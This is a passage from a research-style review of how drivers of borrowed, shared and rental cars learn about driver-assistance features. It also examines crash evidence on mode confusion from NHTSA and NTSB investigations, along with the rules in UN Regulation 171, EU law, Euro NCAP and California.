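The AAA Foundation's questions about borrowed cars covered only cars from outside the household. They left out borrowing by the owner's husband, wife or teenage child, who may be the car's most frequent borrower.

The survey suggests that many households share a car. About 28% of new-car buyers had only one vehicle in the household, but only about 10% lived alone. So at least 18% or so lived with someone else and had only one vehicle, though some of those other people were presumably children too young to drive. More than half of all buyers also made the decision with someone else, who might have missed the salesperson's explanation or never visited the dealership.

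The best evidence on these drivers comes from only a few interviews. Reyes and Roe interviewed ten American drivers for *An Investigation of the Factors Surrounding Crashes and Near-Crashes of ADAS-Equipped Vehicles* (2025). Two said their spouse had dealt with the dealership. One was driving a spouse's car during the incident discussed in the interview and had taken no part in buying it.

When the researchers asked this driver to explain forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, part of the answer described ACC. The driver said the car had slowed to 40 miles an hour behind another vehicle without the driver realising. Someone who mistakes this for emergency braking may not realise they can switch ACC off or choose a longer gap. But several people who had bought their own cars also mixed up functions, so the mistake may have had nothing to do with who owned the car.

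Some drivers also learn from family or friends. Another of the ten drivers already knew how to use ACC because their spouse had a car with it. In Greatbatch and colleagues' focus groups, people often said that one of their children or a close friend had explained the functions. How much a second driver learns this way probably depends on whether anyone thinks to mention a function that acts only occasionally, such as LKA.

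### Settings the last driver chose

A driver who knows which functions the car has may still be surprised by how someone else set them. Some settings reset when the driver switches off the car, while others can last for months. Hyundai told Which? that drivers can deactivate legally required functions each time they start the car, and it recommends that customers adjust the settings to their taste. A person who borrows the car may therefore find LKA on again but another setting changed from what the manual describes as normal.

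A driver who isn't told how adaptive cruise control (ACC) is set may find the car following more closely than expected. At 110 km/h, a driver used to a two-second gap expects to be about 61 metres behind the car ahead. If the last driver chose one second and the car keeps that setting, ACC will follow at about 31 metres. The new driver may think ACC is faulty, or may trust it and have much less time to react if it fails to brake.

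Drivers can also confuse warning settings with those for automated functions. Reyes and Roe thought this might have happened in one car in their study, which had three timing settings for forward collision warning and three gap settings for ACC. If a driver trying to shorten the ACC gap accidentally sets the collision warning to come later, the next driver may get less notice of a crash.

Personal profiles, which store each driver's settings separately, can prevent some of these problems, but only if the car loads the right one. If drivers have to choose a profile from a menu, a borrower in a hurry may drive with the owner's. Some cars can choose the profile by recognising a key or phone, but someone who borrows the owner's key may then get the owner's settings. When a couple walk up to the car together, each with a phone that unlocks it, the car could load the passenger's profile.

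If a new profile starts with the factory settings, a driver who has got used to the car under someone else's profile may find that it behaves differently under their own.

The same problem affects explanations on the car's screen. If the car shows its explanation of lane centring only until someone dismisses it, the first owner may do so on the day of delivery. A spouse who uses the same profile will then never see it, nor will a later buyer unless someone resets the car. If the car recorded dismissals separately for each phone, a spouse with their own phone would see the message, but a visitor who borrowed the owner's key would not.

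Drivers can also be wrong about whether their car saves their settings. One of Reyes and Roe's interviewees said their car prompted them at every start to choose whether to turn on all the functions they had previously selected. The researchers checked the manual and other material from the manufacturer and found no sign of such a feature. A driver with this belief could sincerely tell a borrower that everything is off until the borrower presses "on".

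No one knows how often inherited settings mislead drivers. The AAA Foundation's researchers identified the complexity of settings as a possible problem but left it out of their survey. A questionnaire might not reveal much anyway, because drivers can't report a setting they never noticed.

### Fatal crashes and unfamiliar cars

Tefft, Benson and Horrey (2019) found that nearly two in five drivers involved in fatal crashes in the United States were not the registered owner of the vehicle. They also found some evidence that being unfamiliar with a vehicle may increase the risk of a crash, although the AAA Foundation calls the evidence only suggestive.

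This isn't evidence about automation, because very few of these vehicles can have had both ACC and lane centring. Greatbatch and colleagues cite an estimate that only 5% of registered American vehicles had such a system even in 2023. Someone in an unfamiliar car may also misjudge its size or brakes, or not know where the controls are.

The two-in-five figure also does not show that borrowing a car is dangerous. If people who aren't the registered owner do two-fifths of all driving and are exactly as safe as owners, they will account for two-fifths of the drivers in fatal crashes. They may know the car well. A woman who drives to work every day in a car registered in her husband's name counts as a non-owner.

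To find out whether unfamiliar automation adds to crash risk, researchers would need to know which functions each car had, which were active before the crash, and how often the driver had used that car. They would also need the same information about similar trips without a crash.

### Ways to reach the next driver

The main proposals are a way to look up a car's equipment, a short printed guide, a briefing from rental staff, and prompts from the car itself. Researchers have tested parts of some of them:

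| Remedy | What studies have measured | What they have not shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup by vehicle number or licence plate | How well owners' beliefs match equipment records | Whether drivers would use it |
| Short printed guide in the car | How many drivers said they used a flip-book | Whether it improved their knowledge or driving |
| Briefing by rental staff | How many renters remember one | Whether it helps |
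| Spoken tutorial in the car | How many drivers accepted it in an unfamiliar car | Whether it works for each new driver of a shared car |

A lookup would be most useful to dealers and used-car buyers, who have time to check. Independent dealers in the Netherlands told Boelhouwer's team that they wanted a central database covering all makes, The Next Web reports. In the United States, the AAA Foundation says, makers and data vendors charge for records of what the factory fitted to a car, and the government's free database is incomplete. Reyes and Roe recommend that registration agencies consider recording a car's driver-assistance functions at first registration, which would keep the information available after the car is resold. Those records would not cover cars already on the road or functions added later by a software update.

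Even a perfect lookup helps only if someone thinks to use it, and a person who borrows a car for an afternoon probably won't type in its number first.

A printed guide takes less effort from the driver. More than half of Greatbatch and colleagues' participants in Virginia said they had used the flip-book. The car was new to them, so this result is more relevant to borrowers and renters than most studies of owners. In the earlier focus groups, owners thought a flip-book could be a helpful reference but should not be the only training.

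The content of such a guide also matters. In the AAA Foundation's experiment with 90 drivers, some of whom learned from a printed guide (US Department of Transportation, 2020), people's first impressions could persist even after they drove the car. A rental firm that copies its text from an advertisement could therefore leave drivers overconfident.

Rental staff could tell customers which functions are on and how to switch them off, though not everyone would listen. In the AAA Foundation's survey, 44% said they would want to learn about a car's systems when renting one and 36% when borrowing one, compared with 88% when buying new and 70% when buying used. (The last two figures come from the detailed results; the summary gives 92% and 73%.) Of those interested in learning about a rental car, 30% would spend five minutes or less doing so. A briefing of two or three minutes would suit nearly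 all interested renters.

Sellers and rental firms may also worry about legal liability. The Motor Ombudsman, a British dispute-resolution service, now expects its member dealers to explain the functions. The used-car dealer who spoke to Autocar objected that his business could be liable if a customer it had "trained" later crashed. The service's managing director replied that members only have to give guidance and can refer customers to information elsewhere. A card with wording from the carmaker might ease the worry about liability, because staff would not have to improvise an explanation.

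Prompts from the car seem the most promising for drivers whom no seller or rental agent will brief. Most drivers who had the spoken tutorial in Virginia used it. It takes about three minutes, and almost all interested renters in the AAA Foundation's survey said they would spend at least that long. After the drive, 66% to 74% of participants said they would use each kind of training if it were available in a rental car. That is well above the survey's 44%, but the participants had just spent two hours in an unfamiliar car and knew what the training was like.

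IIHS has suggested something similar, in which the driver sees a message on the car's screen that a function is present and can watch a short video about it. The maker could build the message from the car's equipment record, so it wouldn't need the words "if equipped". The message could also show the current settings, such as the gap that ACC will keep, which a printed card can't do.

The hardest part is deciding when to show the message. If it appeared every time the car started, owners would soon dismiss it. If it appeared only for a new key or phone, anyone who borrowed the owner's would not see it. A permanent "New to this car?" button on the start screen would avoid both problems, but the driver would have to press it. Rental firms know when the driver changes, so they could have the message appear at the start of every rental.

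## Whether not knowing leads to crashes

Better manuals, briefings and start-up messages can prevent crashes only if drivers' ignorance helps cause them. Researchers often assume it does. Mohammad and colleagues, for example, write that overlooking a car's functions or overestimating them results in "mode confusion at critical moments". One of the two works they cite for this, the Dutch licence-plate survey by Harms and colleagues, did not observe anyone driving.

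The claim has four steps. A driver does not know something about the car, such as whether lane centring is on. Because of this, the driver does the wrong thing or does nothing. For a moment, neither the driver nor the car is properly in control, and then the car hits something. Each kind of evidence covers only part of this sequence:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
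| Surveys of owners | Drivers don't know | What they do in traffic |
| Road studies | A driver mistakes the mode and lets go of the wheel | Crashes, which are too rare to expect in short drives |
| Simulator studies | Drivers who know less react later | Real danger and years of experience |
| Crash investigations | Nobody controlled the car, and harm followed | Usually, what the driver believed |
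| Comparisons of crash rates | Cars with a function crash more or less often | What drivers knew or did |

Crash investigators work backwards from the crash, and they often find that the driver neither braked nor steered. The driver may have been wrong about which mode the car was in, may not have been looking, or may have known the mode and trusted it too much.

### Tesla crashes after a nudge of the wheel

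The crash records that come closest to showing mode confusion are in NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, regulates vehicle safety in the United States. Its investigators reviewed 956 crashes between January 2018 and August 2023 in which Tesla's Autopilot had allegedly been in use:

| Kind of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
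| --- | --- | --- |
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost its grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver apparently overrode the steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Other crashes, including those with Tesla's FSD Beta software | 112 | 1 |
| Excluded: Autopilot was unrelated or not fully on | 81 | 7 |
| Excluded: another vehicle was at fault, or the cause was unclear | 296 | 8 |

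In the 111 accidental overrides, the driver seems to have "inadvertently or unknowingly" switched off lane centring by turning the wheel hard enough, while adaptive cruise control (ACC) stayed on. The car then left its lane without slowing down. NHTSA studied 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened less than five seconds after the override. ACC was still maintaining the car's speed, so these drivers, unlike those in Wilson and colleagues' road study, could not tell from the speed that something had switched off.

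Drivers who thought the car was still steering could well crash in this way, and most Tesla owners in Mueller and colleagues' survey believed that lane centring stays on while they steer. But a belief this common would also be common among drivers who crash, even if it did no harm. NHTSA names driver disengagement, combined with Autopilot's design, as the key contributor, and someone who knocks the wheel with a knee while reading a text may have no belief about lane centring at all. The investigators worked mainly from data logs, videos and Tesla's descriptions, which can show that a driver overrode the steering but not what the driver thought had happened.

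The systems NHTSA tested from other makers paused lane centring when the driver steered, then resumed it automatically. In one of those cars, the same nudge might have had no consequences. The danger of misunderstanding the steering therefore depends partly on the system's design.

The 111 crashes may include many drivers who were simply not paying attention, but the count may leave out cases of mode confusion. A driver who thought Autopilot was on when it was off would probably be among the 81 crashes that NHTSA excluded because Autopilot was unrelated to the crash or not fully on.

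The 211 frontal crashes are clearer evidence of inattention. For 109 of them, NHTSA could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. In 59 it was visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for ten seconds or more. Where the data showed how drivers had responded, 82% had braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. Autopilot was on in these crashes, so drivers who thought it was on were correct. Some drivers may still have misunderstood what the system could do and expected the car to brake for the obstacle.

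Tesla recalled the cars in December 2023. According to NHTSA's summary on closing the investigation, Tesla described a remedy meant to make driver warnings more effective and "to reduce mode confusion". This shows that Tesla considered mode confusion worth addressing, but it doesn't show how many of the crashes mode confusion had caused.

### The two BlueCruise crashes

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, looked more closely at individual drivers in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), which covers two crashes involving Ford Mustang Mach-E cars in hands-free BlueCruise mode. On 24 February 2024, one hit a stationary Honda in San Antonio at about 75 mph (120 km/h), killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another hit a stopped car in Philadelphia at about 72 mph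 (117 km/h) and pushed it into a second stopped car, killing the drivers of both stopped cars. In each crash, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered to avoid the collision.

Both Ford drivers told police that the automation was on, and they were right. The San Antonio driver also seems to have kept track of mode changes earlier in the trip. BlueCruise twice switched from hands-free to a mode that requires hands on the wheel, and each time the car detected his hands within two seconds of showing an alert. That recording ended five and a half minutes before the crash, but nothing in the later data suggests that he mistook the mode.

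The NTSB attributed the San Antonio crash to the driver's distraction, probably by the navigation screen, and traced that distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise. In the last 30 seconds before the crash, the driver looked away from the road for 14 to 20 seconds in total and received two alerts. In the last five seconds, he glanced at the road three times, for about one second in total. These glances were too short for him to recognise the Honda as a hazard, but each one reset the timer for the next alert.

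The NTSB blamed the Philadelphia crash on the driver's impairment by alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, together with distraction, overreliance on the automation, and speed on a road with a 45 mph limit. The driver-facing camera system recorded her as looking ahead, but a photograph it took two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone. When investigators placed a phone at the top of the steering wheel in a similar car, the system classified looking at the phone as looking at the road.

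The NTSB also says that unfamiliarity with the system's capabilities was not a factor in either crash, or in any of its earlier investigations of Level 2 crashes. That claim is too strong for the Philadelphia crash, because the NTSB says elsewhere that it could not determine how well the driver knew the car or BlueCruise. The driver had the same surname as the car's registered owner, so she may have borrowed it from a relative.

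The case that not knowing led to a crash is stronger for San Antonio. That driver had bought the car new, its odometer read nearly 12,000 miles, and he showed knowledge of BlueCruise when he spoke to Ford. But surveys show that owners don't reliably learn the limits of these systems, even with long experience. The limit directly relevant to this crash was that above 65 mph, the car's adaptive cruise control was designed not to slow for a vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving.

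The owner's manual did not mention this. It said emergency braking worked for stationary vehicles at speeds up to the car's maximum, but warned that darkness and other conditions could weaken it. The NTSB found this description "somewhat conflicting" and could not tell whether the braking system should have been expected to act. A driver who had read the whole manual could therefore have expected the car to brake for the Honda.

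So the San Antonio driver knew which mode he was in, but he may not have known how it would respond to a stopped car. Knowing this might not have changed his behaviour, since the manual also told him to keep his eyes on the road at all times.

Ford told CNN, in a story carried by KTVZ, that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That doesn't settle whether drivers understood the system, because a system can work as designed and still surprise its driver. WardsAuto reports that NHTSA's defects office has also opened an investigation of the two crashes.

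Earlier NTSB investigations of Level 2 crashes also found that drivers were inattentive or distracted because they relied too much on the automation. In the 2016 crash at Williston, Florida, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip but had detected the driver's hands for only 25 seconds. NHTSA closed its own investigation of that crash without identifying a defect trend. In a later crash at Mountain View, California, the driver was playing a game on his phone. The drivers in these crashes could have known which mode their car was in and still relied on it too much.

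### Drivers who understood ACC reacted sooner

The best direct evidence that knowledge affects driving comes from a simulator study by Gaspar, Carney and colleagues, *Mapping drivers' mental models of adaptive cruise control to performance* (2021), which compared drivers who understood ACC well with drivers who did not. According to the full report on the experiment, *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies* (2020), the researchers gave 231 people a four-question quiz and left out the 91 who got exactly two right. They then taught the better scorers about ACC's functions and limits, and taught the others little more than how to operate it. The final groups had 39 drivers each. On a longer test before the main drive, the better-informed group got 92% of the questions about limits right and the other got 47%.

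During the main drive, ACC failed to respond to three hazards: a slow motorcycle, a work zone, and a vehicle ahead that had drifted towards the shoulder. Among drivers who switched ACC off, those in the weak group did so later. The weak group also came closer to the hazards. If knowledge made no difference, differences this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time for timing and about 4% for distance.

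There were eight collisions, five in the weak group and three in the strong group. If both groups were equally likely to crash, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 73% of the time, so this is very little evidence of a difference between them.

When drivers approached a slow vehicle, which ACC did respond to, the groups reacted about equally fast. Drivers in the weak group were more likely to leave ACC on, but this was less of a problem because ACC was already slowing the car. Knowing ACC's limits therefore seems to help mainly when the automation fails.

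The two groups also differed in experience, however. Eighteen of the 39 drivers in the strong group had driven a car with ACC before, compared with three in the weak group. That experience, or whatever made these people interested in ACC, may partly explain their faster reactions. Higher test scores also went with faster reactions in the study, with correlations of about 0.31 to 0.36, which means the scores accounted for 10% to 13% of the variation in reaction time. Leaving out people with middling test scores probably made the link look stronger than it is among drivers in general.

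Knowledge may also affect where drivers look. *Advanced vehicle technology*, a conference paper on 78 drivers using ACC in a simulator, reports that those with more accurate mental models looked at the road ahead more often early in the drive. DeGuzman found that a short video about the driver's responsibility reduced long glances away from the road. If drivers watch the road less because they don't understand the system, crash investigators will correctly record inattention, but their reports won't show the lack of understanding that led to it.

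In *Delineating Clusters of Learners for Driver Assistance Technologies*, Lenneman, Mangus and colleagues (2020) interviewed 52 recent car buyers over about six months and classified them as expert, skilled, moderate, uninformed or misinformed. When traffic stops ahead, an uninformed driver may expect nothing of ACC, while a misinformed one may wait for it to brake. The groups came from interview data such as ratings of trust, satisfaction and understanding, so the study shows that some owners remain uninformed or misinformed, but not whether they drive worse or crash more.

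### Emergency braking can help drivers who don't know they have it

Emergency functions provide the best evidence against a general link between ignorance and crashes. The NTSB cites research showing that forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking reduce crashes and make the remaining ones less severe. Such studies compare cars with and without the functions, regardless of what their drivers know. Many drivers of the equipped cars probably don't know they have these functions, since in the Dutch survey of business drivers, fewer than half of those whose cars had emergency braking knew about it.

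Suppose emergency braking prevents 40% of rear-end crashes on average, half of the drivers don't know they have it, and both groups would otherwise crash equally often. If it worked only for the drivers who knew, it would have to prevent 80% of their rear-end crashes. It seems more likely that it helps both groups.

Emergency braking needs no decision from the driver. Not knowing about it may have some advantages, since drivers won't deliberately rely on a function they have never heard of or switch it off. The driver has to react to a collision warning, but someone who doesn't know what the chime means may still look up in time.

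Continuous steering and speed control require much more of the driver, who has to recognise when the system can't handle a situation and take over. A driver who misunderstands this can lose the benefit of the automation or end up worse off than without it. Lane keeping assistance (LKA) falls between the two, because it acts by itself but moves a wheel the driver is holding, and a startled driver may steer against it.

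Crash rates fit this distinction, though only loosely. A 2024 IIHS study, the newest comparison the NTSB describes, looked at Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. Cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates than the same or similar cars with only crash-avoidance functions.

Partial automation could still affect crash risk while it is on. If owners used it for 10% of their driving, crash risk were otherwise even, and it prevented a fifth of the crashes in that time, their total crashes would fall by only about 2%. A change that small would be very hard to detect. An increase in crashes caused by mode confusion could go unnoticed for the same reason.

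Even emergency braking helps only when it detects the hazard. It was on in both Fords but did not activate in either crash. In Philadelphia, the car requested a collision warning no more than 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any driver to respond.

### Why crash records cannot give a rate

Researchers can't calculate how often mode confusion leads to a crash, because nobody knows how many crashes involved a driver who was wrong about which mode the car was in, or how much driving people do while mistaken.

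Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes, such as those that kill someone or set off an airbag, if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. The rule leaves out some of the clearest cases of mode confusion. If a driver tries to turn on lane centring, doesn't notice that it hasn't come on, lets go of the wheel and crashes, the maker need not report the crash unless the system had been on within those 30 seconds. The rule also doesn't cover crashes that follow an unexpected pull from LKA alone.

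Carmakers also differ in how many crashes they hear about. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of all those reported, while Ford had reported 35. Tesla learned of most of its crashes from data sent by the cars. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash when the NTSB contacted it a month later. The totals therefore can't show which company's system is safer.

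Even Tesla's count is incomplete. According to NHTSA, Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. Tesla also doesn't receive the data if the car has no mobile signal or the crash damages its antenna.

Police often can't tell whether the automation was on, let alone what the driver believed. The NTSB says that without Ford's help, neither its own investigators nor local police could have determined whether BlueCruise was active. In the San Antonio car, the main BlueCruise module recorded nothing about the crash.

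Investigators have to rely largely on drivers' own accounts of what they believed, and drivers may have reasons not to be frank. The San Antonio driver told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road" and did not remember any alerts, although the data show two in the last half-minute. The Philadelphia driver estimated her speed at no more than 64 mph, at least 8 mph below the recorded speed. She later faced a charge of DUI homicide, and the case had no trial date as of March 2026, according to Newsday. The NTSB was unable to interview either driver.

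These drivers may have been protecting themselves, or they may have remembered badly after a violent crash. It would be just as hard to tell whether a driver who says "I thought the car was steering" was really confused about which mode the car was in or is trying to shift the blame to the carmaker.

Better recording could help with some of these cases. The NTSB wants new cars to record, among other data, refused attempts to turn the system on. If a log showed a refused attempt and the driver then let go of the wheel, that would be strong evidence that the driver thought the car was steering.

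## What regulators and safety raters require

Regulators already specify much of the information a car must give its driver, although nobody knows how often mode confusion leads to a crash. They place nearly all of these duties on carmakers, who must design a clear display and write plain instructions. Hardly any rule requires anyone to explain the car to the person about to drive it.

### UN Regulation 171

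UNECE's Regulation No 171, on driver control assistance systems (DCAS), took effect in September 2024. Sixty-one parties apply it, according to GlobalAutoRegs, but the United States does not.

The regulation also leaves out some cars that steer and control their speed together. Under paragraph 1.2, Regulation 171 does not cover a steering function approved under Regulation No 79, the older UN rule on steering, unless the maker declares it part of a DCAS. This applies even when the function works alongside adaptive cruise control (ACC). Drivers would therefore have no way to tell if two cars with the same steering-wheel symbol were subject to different rules, as they could be.

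Paragraph 5.5.3 requires the system to be off at each new start, except when the car restarts its own engine, for instance at traffic lights. Only a deliberate action by the driver can turn it on. Even after the driver presses the button, the system won't help with steering unless the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened and the car can monitor the driver. The car must also be within the system's limits as far as it can detect, with no relevant fault and with its other required safety systems working.

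When the driver turns the system off, the car must not fall back to another function that continuously steers or controls speed. One press therefore ends both steering and speed control, whereas braking may end only the speed control.

Paragraph 5.5.4.1 lists what the car must tell the driver:

- whether the system or feature is in stand-by or active
- any manoeuvre under way, and any that the system proposes or intends
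- any action the driver needs to take
- limits that the system has reached or detects ahead
- faults, unless the system is off

The list doesn't include "off", so a driver who wrongly thinks lane centring is on may have to notice that a symbol is missing. People had trouble with questions that required this when Mueller and colleagues tested them on the Mercedes display.

Other parts of the paragraph are more like aims than measurable requirements. Messages must be "unambiguous" and must encourage drivers to understand the system's state and their own tasks. Makers must convince the approval authority that their messages do this, but the paragraph doesn't specify what share of drivers must understand a symbol, what colour means active, or how many seconds before a limit the notice must come. A later paragraph, 5.5.4.2, includes an example picture for the request to put hands back on the wheel,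 and makers must show something similar.

Paragraph 5.6 covers information outside the car. Besides the manual, the maker must provide free, easily accessible material in words that a non-technical reader can understand. It must explain the driver's responsibilities, what the system can and can't do, its modes and how it changes between them, how to override it, and what its messages mean. The maker may not describe the system in a way that would mislead customers about its capabilities, limits or level of automation.

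This list is better than what most owners see, but it has two gaps. The material must deal with "the specific vehicle type", and under the regulation cars count as one type even if some lack optional features. A maker could apparently comply with a video about assisted lane changes even if half the cars can't make them, which is the same problem as "if equipped" in printed manuals. The maker also has to provide the material but doesn't have to get anyone to look at it. UNECE acknowledges in its introduction that neither the regulation nor the authority can guarantee that drivers review and understand it.

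### Manoeuvres that the car starts itself

The original regulation allowed manoeuvres such as lane changes only if the driver commanded or confirmed them. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) summarises a first series of amendments, which covers manoeuvres that the system starts itself and lets some systems omit requests to hold the wheel. The amendments became binding on 26 September 2025, after no party objected for six months, according to a United Nations notice (2025).

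A second series goes further, with rules for system-initiated manoeuvres away from highways and during periods when the car is not prompting the driver to hold the wheel, along with stricter driver monitoring, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* records that the UN's vehicle forum adopted this series in June 2026. If the same six-month period applies, it can't bind anyone before late December.

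These amendments make it harder to teach drivers what their cars can do, because "keep your hands on the wheel" was the easiest rule to teach about Level 2 and no longer applies to every Level 2 car. Under the original rules, above 10 km/h, the car must alert the driver to hold the wheel after five seconds with their hands off it, or after ten if it can confirm that they are looking where they should. A driver who lets go may therefore see no sign for up to ten seconds that the car requires hands on the wheel.

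A lane change initiated by the system could also surprise someone who has borrowed the car. The original text included placeholders for such manoeuvres without approving them, and called for at least three seconds' notice where possible, or about 92 metres of travel at 110 km/h. Delegates later voted to remove these references from the original version to reduce the risk of misreading.

Some governments doubted the need for so many changes. In January 2026, China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. The chair of the task force replied that each version added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems in the last one, but did not say whether such evidence existed. Norway also worried that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres could bring DCAS too close to automated driving.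 Drivers might well have trouble telling the two apart.

European Union member states may vote on 15 December 2026 on whether to approve the system Tesla used to call "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", according to a *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a safety group. ETSC had already objected to hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026). France will vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). Claims Journal reported in July that a Swedish transport authority had recommended voting against approval unless Tesla disabled the system's ability to exceed speed limits. Regulation 171 forbids a setting that would keep the car a fixed amount above the limit by default.

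UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the UN forum also approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, with common safety requirements and a shared method of checking them. The new UN regulation, No 185, covers cars, buses and lorries, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If a car has both DCAS and an automated system, Regulation 171 requires the DCAS status display to be unmistakably different from the automated system's, and the free material must explain how the car moves between the two. A driver who reads neither the display nor the material could still confuse the two systems.

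### Why one function starts off and another starts on

By contrast, European law requires emergency functions to be on every time the driver switches on the car. The EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019, which has applied to all new cars since July 2024, sets this rule for speed-limit assistance, automatic emergency braking and emergency lane keeping. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) also includes "default ON" in its definition of emergency lane keeping.

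Drivers can switch these functions off, but only until the next start. The law lets them switch off emergency braking and emergency lane keeping only one at a time, through a sequence of actions. It also requires an easy way to silence the audible warnings of these two functions without switching off the functions. Speed-limit assistance must let drivers exceed the limit it detects.

The difference makes sense because emergency braking works even for drivers who don't know they have it, whereas lane centring needs a driver to supervise it. Drivers who don't know about emergency braking would probably never switch it on if it were off by default. If lane centring were on by default, the car would steer for drivers who didn't know they had to supervise it. UNECE's introduction also raises the concern that drivers supervise less as a system gets better. Having to switch the system on deliberately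 at least marks when the driver takes on supervising it.

| | DCAS under Regulation 171 | Emergency functions under EU law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State at each start | Off | On |
| What the driver must do to use it | Press something, then supervise | Nothing |
| If the last driver switched it off | Still off | On again |
| If the last driver left it on | Off | On |
| Likely surprise for a driver who knows of neither | Pressing "cruise" and getting steering too | A tug, a chime or sudden braking |

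The rule that these functions stay off until the driver turns them on works quite well for a driver who knows of neither. They can drive for years without lane centring and lose only some comfort. The danger comes when they press a button to turn on one function and it turns on two. Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to make the DCAS controls clearly identifiable, but it allows a single control to have several functions.

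Requiring a function to be on protects drivers in an emergency even if they don't know about it, but it can occasionally confuse them. This is mainly a problem with emergency lane keeping, because a driver who doesn't know about it may steer against the correction. The law could keep the function on and also require a short message the first time a new driver uses the car.

Both rules also prevent the previous driver's on-off choices from carrying over to the next driver, though other settings, such as the gap that ACC keeps to the car ahead, may carry over.

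### How Euro NCAP scores names and displays

Regulators set a minimum that a car must meet before it can go on sale. Euro NCAP instead awards points, which can encourage makers to do more. Version 1.2 of its protocol, dated July 2026, gives up to 25 points for what the maker tells consumers and 25 for how the car shows the system's status:

| Item | Points | What earns them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System name | 10 | Contains "assist" or a variant; 5 points if it has neither that nor a word such as "auto" or "pilot" |
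| Marketing | 5 | Never implies more automation than the car has |
| Quick start guide | 5 | 3 for a guide to the controls, use and limits, separate from the handbook; 2 more if a tutorial can play on the car's screen |
| Handbook | 5 | Makes clear that the system only assists, and explains its operation and limits |
| Continuous status display | 20 | 10 for showing it in the instrument panel or head-up display, 5 for showing it at all times, 5 for using green |
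| Change of status | 5 | 2.5 for a visible change, 2.5 for a vibration or sound when the car gives less help |

Euro NCAP's display points cover four situations: no assistance, speed control alone, speed control with steering, and a vehicle ahead. A car can therefore earn points for showing that it is giving no help, the case missing from the UN list. It can't earn any status points if the driver can disable the main indicator and still use the system. This rule would prevent one driver from turning off a status signal that the next driver needs, but it doesn't clearly cover the speed-limit chime, which Regulation 171 lets drivers turn off permanently.

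The first row gives some odd results when applied to real names. BMW's "Driving Assistant Plus" and Audi's "Traffic Jam Assist" would earn 10 points, "BlueCruise" probably 5, and "Autopilot" none. Tesla's name change in Europe from "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" to "Tesla Assisted Driving" would raise that system's score from 0 to 10. Nissan's "ProPILOT Assist" contains both a rewarded word and a forbidden one, and the criteria don't specify which determines the score. Teoh's survey supports marking down "Autopilot", but nobody has shown that adding "assist" to a name makes drivers supervise better.

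These 50 points are half of a score called Driver Engagement. The other half comes from monitoring the driver and from how the car responds when the driver steers. Euro NCAP compares this score with one for Vehicle Assistance, which measures how well the car controls speed and steering, and keeps the lower of the two:

Total = min(Vehicle Assistance, Driver Engagement) + Safety Backup

Safety Backup covers what happens in a failure, in an emergency or when the driver becomes unresponsive. A car needs 160 of the 200 points for "Very Good", 140 for "Good", 120 for "Moderate" and 100 for "Entry".

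Suppose a car has a system called "Lane Pilot". It gets no points for the name, 5 for honest marketing, 3 for a printed quick start guide and 5 for the handbook, a total of 13. Its display gets 15 of 20 points because it is always visible in the instrument panel but uses blue. The car gets another 2.5 points because a symbol changes when the steering help stops, though nothing vibrates. Monitoring and the response to steering add a combined 40 points, bringing the Driver Engagement score to 70.5.

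If the car scores 70.5 for Driver Engagement, 85 for Vehicle Assistance and 75 for Safety Backup, its total is 70.5 + 75 = 145.5, which is "Good", because only the lower of the first two scores counts. If the maker then renames the system "Lane Assist" (10 more points), puts a tutorial on the screen (2), changes blue to green (5) and adds a vibration (2.5), Driver Engagement rises to 90. Vehicle Assistance is now the lower score, so the total becomes 85 + 75 = 160 and the car is rated "Very Good", although its steering has not improved.

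That gives the maker a strong reason to improve its display. But a maker whose system is mediocre has less to gain from explaining it well. If Vehicle Assistance had been only 65, none of these changes would have added a point, because 65 would have been the lower score before and after them.

A car could also be graded "Good" with no points for information and status. It would total 140, enough for that grade, if it scored the full 50 for the rest of Driver Engagement, at least 50 for Vehicle Assistance and 90 for Safety Backup. The grades are separate from the star rating. Euro NCAP links the two through minimum scores for driver monitoring and for the response to steering, but not through scores for names, guides or status displays.

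The test car also has every relevant option, including any that require a subscription, so buyers can't tell from a grade what is fitted to the car on the forecourt.

### Notices and names in California and China

California is unusual in requiring sellers to tell buyers about a car's partial automation. Since January 2023, its Vehicle Code has required anyone selling a new car with such a feature to give the buyer a separate notice at delivery that names the feature and clearly describes its functions and limits. Owners must also receive this notice when a software update adds such a feature.

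The law covers only Level 2 features, which steer and control speed together. A new car with lane keeping assistance (LKA) and emergency braking but no Level 2 feature needs no notice, even though those two functions act without the driver's request. The law also doesn't require the seller to demonstrate anything or check that the buyer has understood.

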